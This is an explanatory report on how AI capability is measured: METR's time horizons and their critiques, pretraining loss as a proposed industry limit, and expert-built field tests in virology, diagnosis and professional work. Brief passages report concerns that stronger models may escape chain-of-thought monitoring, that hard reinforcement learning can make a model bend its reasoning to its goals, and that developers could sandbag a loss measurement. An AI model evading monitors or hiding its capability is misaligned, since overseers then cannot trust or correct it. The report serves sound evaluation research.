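If the unit applies to any task, it should give sensible results outside programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, tested this on nine existing benchmarks and on data about Tesla's self-driving software. METR combined published scores with measured or estimated human times and ran almost no new experiments.

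Many leaderboards give only a total score, which isn't enough to work out both a horizon and a slope. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. This shortcut works acceptably when the true slope is near 0.6, and on METR's own tasks the results were usually within 25% of those from the full method. But the true slope is much steeper on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, so the shortcut produced a far longer horizon from OpenAI o4-mini's high total score than the detailed data supported.

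| Field | Horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

The main finding was that time horizons grew at similar rates in most fields but differed enormously in length. Computer use improved about as fast as mathematics but was roughly two years behind. No field showed growth clearly slower than exponential, though self-driving improved far more slowly than the rest. METR warned that the figures for any one benchmark were noisy and that some horizons fell outside the range of task lengths in the data.

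The method broke down for video understanding. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which reflects the measure more than the model's ability. One possible explanation was that much of the footage in long videos is irrelevant. METR checked this by running GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with notes on how much of each video mattered, and found at most a very weak relationship. METR thinks that a question about a long video doesn't involve more steps than a question about a short one. It left video out of the main comparison under a rule that drops a benchmark if most models have a slope below 0.25.

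Price was also a poor substitute for time. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with known fees, and a job's fee did not correlate significantly with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR advised against calculating a "task value horizon" from this data.

Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR graph* for the AI news site Transformer, doesn't accept the other benchmarks as independent support. In a reply on the site, he argues that annotators guessed many of the human times, that the tasks are as unrealistic as METR's own, and that AI companies tune their models for all of them. Errors with a common cause can produce matching trends. METR concedes much of this. It expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, and suspects that researchers tend to build them where progress is about to happen. The objection weakens the evidence for a shared rate of growth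 more than the evidence for different levels, because tuning and guesswork would have to be very uneven to create a gap of 40 times or more.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve that can rise steeply in some places and level off in others but never falls. They used the same curve for all the models to convert human minutes into difficulty for AI.

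The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes a few minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

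The two statisticians checked that the flexible curve wasn't just following noise by dividing the tasks into five groups and predicting the results for each group from the other four. Both versions of their method that they tested beat a refined version of METR's on all twelve measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from six models of about GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding has little bearing on how long the latest horizons are.

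Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability from all its results without converting it into minutes. The rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of time. This supports the trend, which they don't dispute, but weakens the claim that the figures are literally minutes of human work. They also see no reason to expect the near-straight line to continue for tasks longer than those in the 228-task set, and the November tasks are much longer.

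### How far off the human times could be

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it is an estimate or comes from only one or two successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The time horizons were less stable, as their uncertainty intervals widened by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

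Failed attempts matter because a task that half of the experts can't finish is harder than the completion times alone suggest. METR left failed attempts out of its original analysis, reasoning that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. In the study of other fields, it corrected for failures where it had the data. On OSWorld, the test of computer use, people succeeded 72% of the time, so METR counted a task with a ten-minute demonstration as taking almost 14 minutes.

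ErnestScribbler also found that if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. This is the effect of one assumed error and shouldn't be read as a margin around every published figure.

The trend holds because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, so the interval between doublings stays the same. Even an error of 2.3 times is only about 1.2 doublings, which at the current pace would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length would matter more because it would distort the estimated growth rate. For example, if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, it would underestimate the long times more than the short ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't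 test for this and has asked METR for the data.

A trend that fits past models well can still be a weak basis for forecasts. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four plausible growth curves to the version 1.1 data. All four fitted equally well and gave similar estimates for past models, but their forecasts differed widely. METR defends the exponential on the grounds that it fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and that nothing so far suggests growth is levelling off. This justifies describing past growth as exponential, but it doesn't rule out a faster or slower curve over the next two years.

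### Whether every kind of difficulty converts into time

Better statistics can't settle whether hours measure the right thing. A task can take a person eight hours because it has a hundred easy steps or because the solution depends on a single idea that is hard to find, and METR's method gives both the same difficulty. A model with a vast memory might see the idea at once but make a mistake somewhere in the hundred steps, while a different model might do the reverse. On this view, human hours correspond to difficulty for AI only roughly, and only within a group of similar tasks.

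Some of METR's own results support this. METR suspects that the hard questions on LiveCodeBench are harder not only because they take longer, which would explain why success falls so steeply with human time there. An extra hour of human time then adds more difficulty in competitive programming than in METR's software tasks, and almost none in questions about video. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

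METR argues that the relationship between human working time and AI success can be tested, so nobody has to assume it. Human time predicts success well on METR's software tasks, and where it predicts poorly, METR recommends reporting a plain percentage instead. A plausible reason for the relationship is that longer tasks have more steps, each with some risk of failure, which lowers the chance of completing them all.

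The philosopher Toby Ord has noted, though, that this explanation leads to a different curve if taken literally. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, the probability of success is 0.5 raised to the power t/h, where t is the task's length and h is the model's 50% horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 84% of one-hour tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks, whereas METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 77% and 23%. The curves agree at 50% and diverge on either side, so the choice of curve affects a 50% horizon less than it affects claims about what a model can do reliably or only occasionally.

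METR also limits what counts as a long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This rule removes one obvious way to inflate a horizon, but it still treats a task of a hundred steps and a task that needs a single idea as equal if they take people the same time. The claim that hours apply to any task is therefore too strong, since they work only where someone has checked that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models.

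### How readers take the chart

METR publishes its results mainly as a chart that plots each model's time horizon against its release date. *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote that many people first encountered the argument for AI's importance through this benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian report that the benchmark helped mobilise support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Those readers mostly saw a single rising line, without the task list or the confidence intervals.

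The horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, though it is often mistaken for how long a model can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go, where a programmer would revise it repeatedly.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so the people it times have no previous knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the code might do a "two-hour" task much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace a day of an experienced employee's work, even in software. Outside software, METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that extrapolations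 of the chart greatly overstate what models can do in real research.

A model's time horizon also doesn't directly show how much it raises productivity. To estimate how much faster a researcher works with a model's help, METR would need to know how long tasks of different lengths take with that help. It considers this a hard calculation that needs much richer data, such as screen recordings.

A model's 50% success rate falls somewhere between always succeeding on half the tasks and having an even chance on each one, though the figure can be mistaken for either. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which was close to the model's horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying a failed task again will therefore often produce another failure.

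## The case for training loss as a shared measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both require people to keep writing harder tasks. Measuring pretraining loss requires only text the model hasn't seen, so a developer can compute it without writing questions, timing people or deciding which abilities matter. OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss figures in late 2026, but the two companies disagree about how much should depend on them.

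### From probabilities to loss and perplexity

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To explain the calculation, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator shows the model "I really like", looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The average of this quantity over all the tokens in a text is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity:

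loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n  and  perplexity = exp(loss)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With some invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

| Next token | Probability | −ln(p) |
|---|---|---|
| really | 25% | 1.39 |
| like | 80% | 0.22 |
| chocolate | 50% | 0.69 |
| Average (the loss) | | 0.77 |

The perplexity is exp(0.77), or about 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 1%, the loss would have been 2.07.

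Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, because an efficient code spends about log₂(1/p) bits on a token with probability p. At a loss of 0.99, a text takes about 1.43 bits per token to store, and at 0.76 it takes about 1.10.

### Pachocki's argument for a common limit

Pachocki argues that most of the techniques developers use only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Predicting how an unfamiliar program continues is easier if one can work out what the program does, so better prediction should bring abilities that nobody trained for separately. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central claim that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression.

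Loss can also be measured on the same text for weak and strong models, and elicitation is not a source of dispute, because the evaluator only reads off probabilities. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, and from GPT-3.5 onwards has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

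Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay from September, that models with better pretraining become much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. OpenAI mainly checks how its models behave by reading that written reasoning, called the chain of thought. A lower loss may therefore mean that a model is both more capable and harder to monitor, which is another reason to watch loss for safety. This may be why his November proposal ties the common limit to progress in monitoring, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought.

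overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values from the essay. The last two columns follow from the formula above.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
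| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 2 | about 50% |

The differences look small for such a large change in what the models can do. Much of any program is routine code that even a weak model predicts well, so the improvement is probably concentrated in a minority of difficult tokens.

Loss has fallen very unevenly. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they are almost three years apart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the faster rate, the fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

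The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the break is an artifact, since the test text is code and recent models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some indirect evidence against Ord's explanation. Perplexity on code correlated strongly with perplexity on web pages and on a miscellaneous set across 19 open-weight models, but these did not include the OpenAI models in question.

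The break appears in loss but not in ECI or METR's MCI, which is also odd. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. If so, a big improvement in raw prediction might not produce an equally big improvement on tests that let models reason at length.

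Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists before adding its own. Losses are hard to compare between companies, are detached from evaluations that anyone could act on, and leave out advances made after pretraining. Fourth, nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. It can't be zero, because even a perfect model couldn't predict some text, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in the loss on OpenAI's code would cover half of the remaining distance if the floor is 0.64, but a tenth if it is 0.16.

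### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit. His first objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He supports this with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) presents these scores alongside OpenAI's losses.

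| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in writing before answering, and Pachocki himself says that such reasoning does not reduce perplexity. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

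The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is more damaging, because the two measures rank the models in opposite order. GPT-4.5 predicts text better, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.89, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

These examples come from a period in which OpenAI's pretraining hardly advanced, so most of the progress had to come from elsewhere. They don't show that a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is uninformative. Ivanov's data give a better idea of how much loss misses. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores among the 19 models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall.

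By that estimate, 52% of the progress (95% interval from 35% to 75%) would continue under a cap on perplexity. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap gave developers a reason to focus entirely on the later stages of training. The annual gain also includes anything else that improved with time, such as tuning to popular benchmarks.

Kaplan also objects that companies barred from improving pretraining will shift their effort to scaling up reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Pachocki himself had described one such danger in September. A model that seems well-intentioned can, after enough training on very hard objectives, learn to bend its reasoning to whatever achieves the goal. So a limit on loss might slow the growth of abilities that escape monitoring while encouraging training that can undo good behaviour. Neither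 company has published data showing which effect is larger.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the evaluation. This makes companies hard to compare even if they are all honest, and it also makes cheating easy.

### Why two companies' losses are not comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. A repetitive codebase is easier to predict than a varied one, so the company with the lower loss may just have the more repetitive code. According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the loss curves are comparable. Even slopes should be compared with care, because the same improvement in a model usually lowers the loss less on text that was already easy to predict.

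A second problem is that loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln(p) add up to 120 for each. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 120 tokens, its model's loss is 1.0. If the other's splits it into 150, its model's loss is 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. This is easy to correct by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, and several OpenAI employees quickly said that a real standard could include the correction. The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve, because GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports that it is unclear whether the published values correct for this.

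Measuring loss doesn't require a list of tasks, but someone still has to choose the test text, and that choice affects the result much as the choice of weights affects a composite index. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a single perplexity figure averages over many kinds of language, and built a public test set that separates 546 of them. For example, if the test text is 90% code and 10% medical notes, a new model could lower the loss on code from 0.9 to 0.8 but raise it on the notes from 2.0 to 2.5. The overall loss would improve from 1.01 to 0.97, even though the model had become worse at predicting medical text.

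Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think comparability is the easier part to fix. A neutral third party could build one test set and run every company's models on it. The third party would need the companies' cooperation, because calculating the loss requires probabilities from each model as it was before later training, and companies with closed models don't normally release those. Ivanov could do his study only because the models he used were open. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's two essays on limits provides for outside checks. Kaplan, by contrast, suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

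### Making a model look worse than it is

A developer that wants to advertise a model has a reason to inflate its benchmark scores. Under a limit on loss, the developer instead gains by making the model appear to predict badly. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

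An auditor would notice that at once, but a much milder version would be enough. If a model with a loss of 0.70 gave the right token a probability of one in a billion at 1% of positions, this would add about 0.2 to its measured loss, raising it to 0.90, about the same as GPT-4o's. The model would still predict the other 99% of the text as well as before.

Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. But loss on ordinary next-token prediction could also get worse without any intent to deceive, for example if a company started training its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps. In a discussion under his post, Davidmanheim concedes that deliberately sabotaging a given test would be trivial, but still considers perplexity harder to game than most other plausible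 metrics.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party administered it. They expect that people would notice flagrant cheating and that the industry could then amend the standard. They see the limit's failure to cover later training as a reason to add further limits. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and that capabilities would then jump if someone lifted or broke the limit, or stole the methods. They still think the delay would probably be useful, but they prefer other ways of slowing development.

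### Which abilities arrive at which value

Anyone with the model and a test text can compute a loss without knowing any mathematics or biology, but nobody can tell from the loss what the model can do. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. People learned that 0.76 was linked to new mathematics only after a model had reached 0.76 and produced the mathematics. Pachocki says that he doesn't know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that current tests may not cover them.

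The biosecurity official from the earlier example would therefore learn little from a loss of 0.70. It would suggest that the model is stronger than its predecessors in some general way, but would not show whether it can explain a failed laboratory procedure. But a biology test covers only the questions its designers thought to ask, and loss can fall sharply before anyone thinks of the right one. This is the best argument for tracking loss, and it supports using loss as an early warning more than as a definition of what is safe.

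Developers can compute a model's loss without knowing what the model can do, but to set a limit of 0.70 rather than 0.65, they would need some idea of what a model could do at each value. Larsen and colleagues avoid the problem by arguing that AI development should slow down now in any case, so the exact threshold matters less, but that argument only helps people who already share their view of the risks.

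Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related measures, including the share of research that AI carries out and how well people oversee its agents. All of these measures require someone to judge what counts as, for example, evading a monitor or doing research, and using loss was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. Pachocki's proposal requires them too, since he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range by the time anyone first uses them.

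## The case for separate tests in each field, read by experts

To find out what a model with a loss of 0.70 can do, a developer has to try it on particular tasks. People who favour separate tests argue that a decision about misuse, patient care or hiring depends on a few specific abilities, and that nobody can judge a score for any of them without knowing how well people in the field do.

Their argument is strongest for tasks that fail if any one part fails. The table shows how often two models get a user through each step of an invented laboratory project, in which all five steps have to succeed.

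| | Four of the steps | Remaining step | Average | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 7% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 17% |

A has the higher average, but if the steps succeed or fail independently, B is more than twice as likely to get someone through every step. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report on how AI companies test for dangerous abilities, calls a step like A's weak one a "bottleneck". Someone who has done the work could tell whether the project needs every step or whether a user could get around the hard one, but a statistician couldn't tell that from the five scores.

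### How specialists build a test

The first step is to choose what to measure. For dangerous abilities, specialists describe how someone might cause harm and mark the steps at which people without training usually fail. For paid work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used official statistics to choose 44 occupations for *GDPval*, including lawyers and nurses. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then selected the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mainly on a computer.

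People from the field then write the tasks. The contributors to OpenAI's GDPval had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They based each task on their own past work, and each consists of a request, usually with files attached, and a finished product. Other people reviewed each task at least three times.

Next, the evaluators choose people to do the same tasks and decide what help to allow them. Experts are the natural comparison if the worry is that a model could give a novice an expert's knowledge, but novices with a search engine are a better comparison for measuring how much difference the model makes.

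Many answers are neither simply right nor simply wrong, so specialists write a rubric, which describes what each grade means. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, used one that physicians wrote for grading diagnoses:

| Grade | Diagnosis | Consequence for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same as the reference, or more specific | None |
| 4 | Right disease, minor detail missing or slightly off | Care would hardly change |
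| 3 | Right general category, major error such as the wrong cause | Different tests or outlook |
| 2 | Superficial resemblance | Investigation goes in the wrong direction |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Probably harmful care |

A diagnosis graded 4 or higher counts as correct, because it would lead a doctor to treat the patient in much the same way as the true diagnosis would. Exact-match scoring would reject a diagnosis that names the same disease in different words. Deciding which differences in wording matter takes medical knowledge.

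If two graders give the same answer different grades, the score depends partly on who did the grading. Evaluators therefore measure agreement, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Nori and colleagues had a language model apply the rubric and compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts. Kappa was 0.70 for diagnoses by their AI system and 0.87 for diagnoses by people. GDPval's graders, who pick the better of two pieces of work, agreed 71% of the time. If there were no ties and wins and losses were equally common, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.42. This rough conversion suggests that professionals find it harder to agree on which business report is better than on whether a diagnosis is correct.

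Finally, the evaluators write down what will count as success, or as cause for concern, before they see any results. Otherwise, they could change the criteria to suit how the model performed.

### Biology: troubleshooting questions and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, measures the ability to work out why an experiment failed, a skill people usually learn at the bench. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, it has 322 questions, some of which include images. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. When the test came out, virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, twice the experts' average. Without that comparison, a reader would take 44% for a failing mark.

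Newer scores need care because developers don't all run the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers only the 107 text questions in a 279-question version, leaving out the 172 that require images, and cautions against reading its results as performance on the full test. The missing questions may well be the closest to laboratory work, where researchers often have to judge cells by looking at them.

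A model that can answer such questions might still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial, the largest public one of its kind. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

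Participants worked alone on five basic laboratory skills, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them, so the staff who measured the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was success on three core tasks that together resemble producing a virus in the laboratory.

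| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (P = 0.059). Experts and professional-level forecasters had expected 27% of the group with models and 12% of the other group to finish. If 27% of the group with models had finished, that would have been about 21 people instead of four.

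Few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a later analysis and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The evidence fits a modest benefit better than no benefit, and it counts against a large benefit for novices using the models of that time.

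Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Novices may also use the models badly, as 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because much of the skill is easier to show than to describe.

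*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used a design that could help separate these explanations. It gave biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, to novices who could consult a model. The results depend partly on whether novices can ask the model the right questions, but not on whether they can do the physical lab work. Comparing a model alone, a novice using a model at a computer, and a novice using a model in a lab would show where the advantage disappears.

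The trial supports the case for field tests, since a general index could not have revealed how little the models helped. It also raises doubts about some of those tests, because the researchers had picked the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about as specialised as a written test can be.

### Medicine: diagnosis one question at a time

Most tests of AI in medicine present a patient's whole file at once, sometimes with a list of possible answers, but a doctor has to decide what to find out. Nori and colleagues, at Microsoft, rebuilt 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to include that decision. The doctor or AI system being tested gets two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to one diagnosis.

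A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals a finding only when a player specifically asks for it. In early trials, when the gatekeeper answered that a result was unavailable, players could infer that they were on the wrong track. The researchers changed it to invent a plausible result for any test that the original case didn't mention. Physicians then checked 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possibly problematic, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

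The benchmark also adds up the price of every test ordered, plus $300 for each visit. This penalises a system that reaches the right answer by ordering every test. In the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's o3 working alone got 78.6% of cases right at about $7,850 per case. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a model play the roles of five doctors, one of whom watches costs. Using o3, it got 79.9% right at about $2,400 per case. An accuracy score alone would have shown almost no difference between the two.

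*Science* published the finished study in October 2026, and Microsoft AI presented it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). 박 (2026) gives the main results in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and web search, 22% without |
| US emergency admissions | 80% | 47% |

The system's lead on the hard cases fell from 61 percentage points to 47 when the doctors were allowed to look things up, though its own score stayed the same. The choice of doctors also matters. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that they were generalists working alone, while hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. The doctors' 36% is a fair baseline for a clinic with no specialist available, but a poor one for a university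 hospital.

The journal cases have another problem, which doctors would spot sooner than statisticians. Every patient in them is ill, and none has a harmless complaint that would pass by itself. A system too quick to diagnose serious disease would lose no marks for it on this test, but in a general practice it would send healthy people for biopsies. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms. The emergency cases are more typical, which answers the worry that the system works only on medical puzzles, but patients admitted to hospital are usually ill too. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

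One finding counts against the case for separate tests. Сизов attributes much of the improvement to stronger general-purpose models, with a further gain from MAI-DxO. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are not specialist medical models.

### Paid work: which of two reports a professional would choose

GDPval has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. A task might call for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. Such work has no answer key, so for 220 of the tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues had graders from the same occupation compare a model's product with a person's, without labels, and say which was better.

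Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in October 2025, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the figure is now a historical baseline. Evaluators can keep using the method after models pass 50% by comparing their work with a stronger model's instead of a professional's.

The graders also explained their choices, and their reasons are more useful to an employer than the overall score. GPT-5 lost mostly because of poor formatting, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. Other professionals then reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They rated its work acceptable but weaker in the largest share of cases, and harmful or dangerously wrong in about 3%, but a win rate counts all these losses equally.

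Because each task comes with working times, the researchers could turn the win rate into something closer to a business decision. Suppose an employee lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

On average, a person needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and won outright 39% of the time. If a person reviews every attempt and does the task themselves whenever the model doesn't win, the expected time is about 360 minutes.

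| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with review and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the three and would still have slowed the employee down. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the employee throws away every product that didn't beat a professional's, but it is also optimistic because it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

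GDPval covers only self-contained computer work with full instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, in part because it had trouble working out what the task required. Real assignments often come with similarly incomplete instructions, so a GDPval score alone is not enough evidence that a model can do a whole job.

### From test results to judgments

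Developers publish most of their field tests in system cards, long documents released with a new model that describe its testing and safeguards. These report results field by field. In the card for its Deep Research system, for example, OpenAI compared the model with specialists on virology troubleshooting, and in the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic compared answers on bioweapons knowledge with several levels of human expertise.

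The companies use these results to make decisions under their safety frameworks, the published policies that set their safety thresholds. One common threshold is whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make a weapon of mass destruction. No single test measures that ability directly, so someone has to judge whether the combined evidence shows that a model has reached the threshold.

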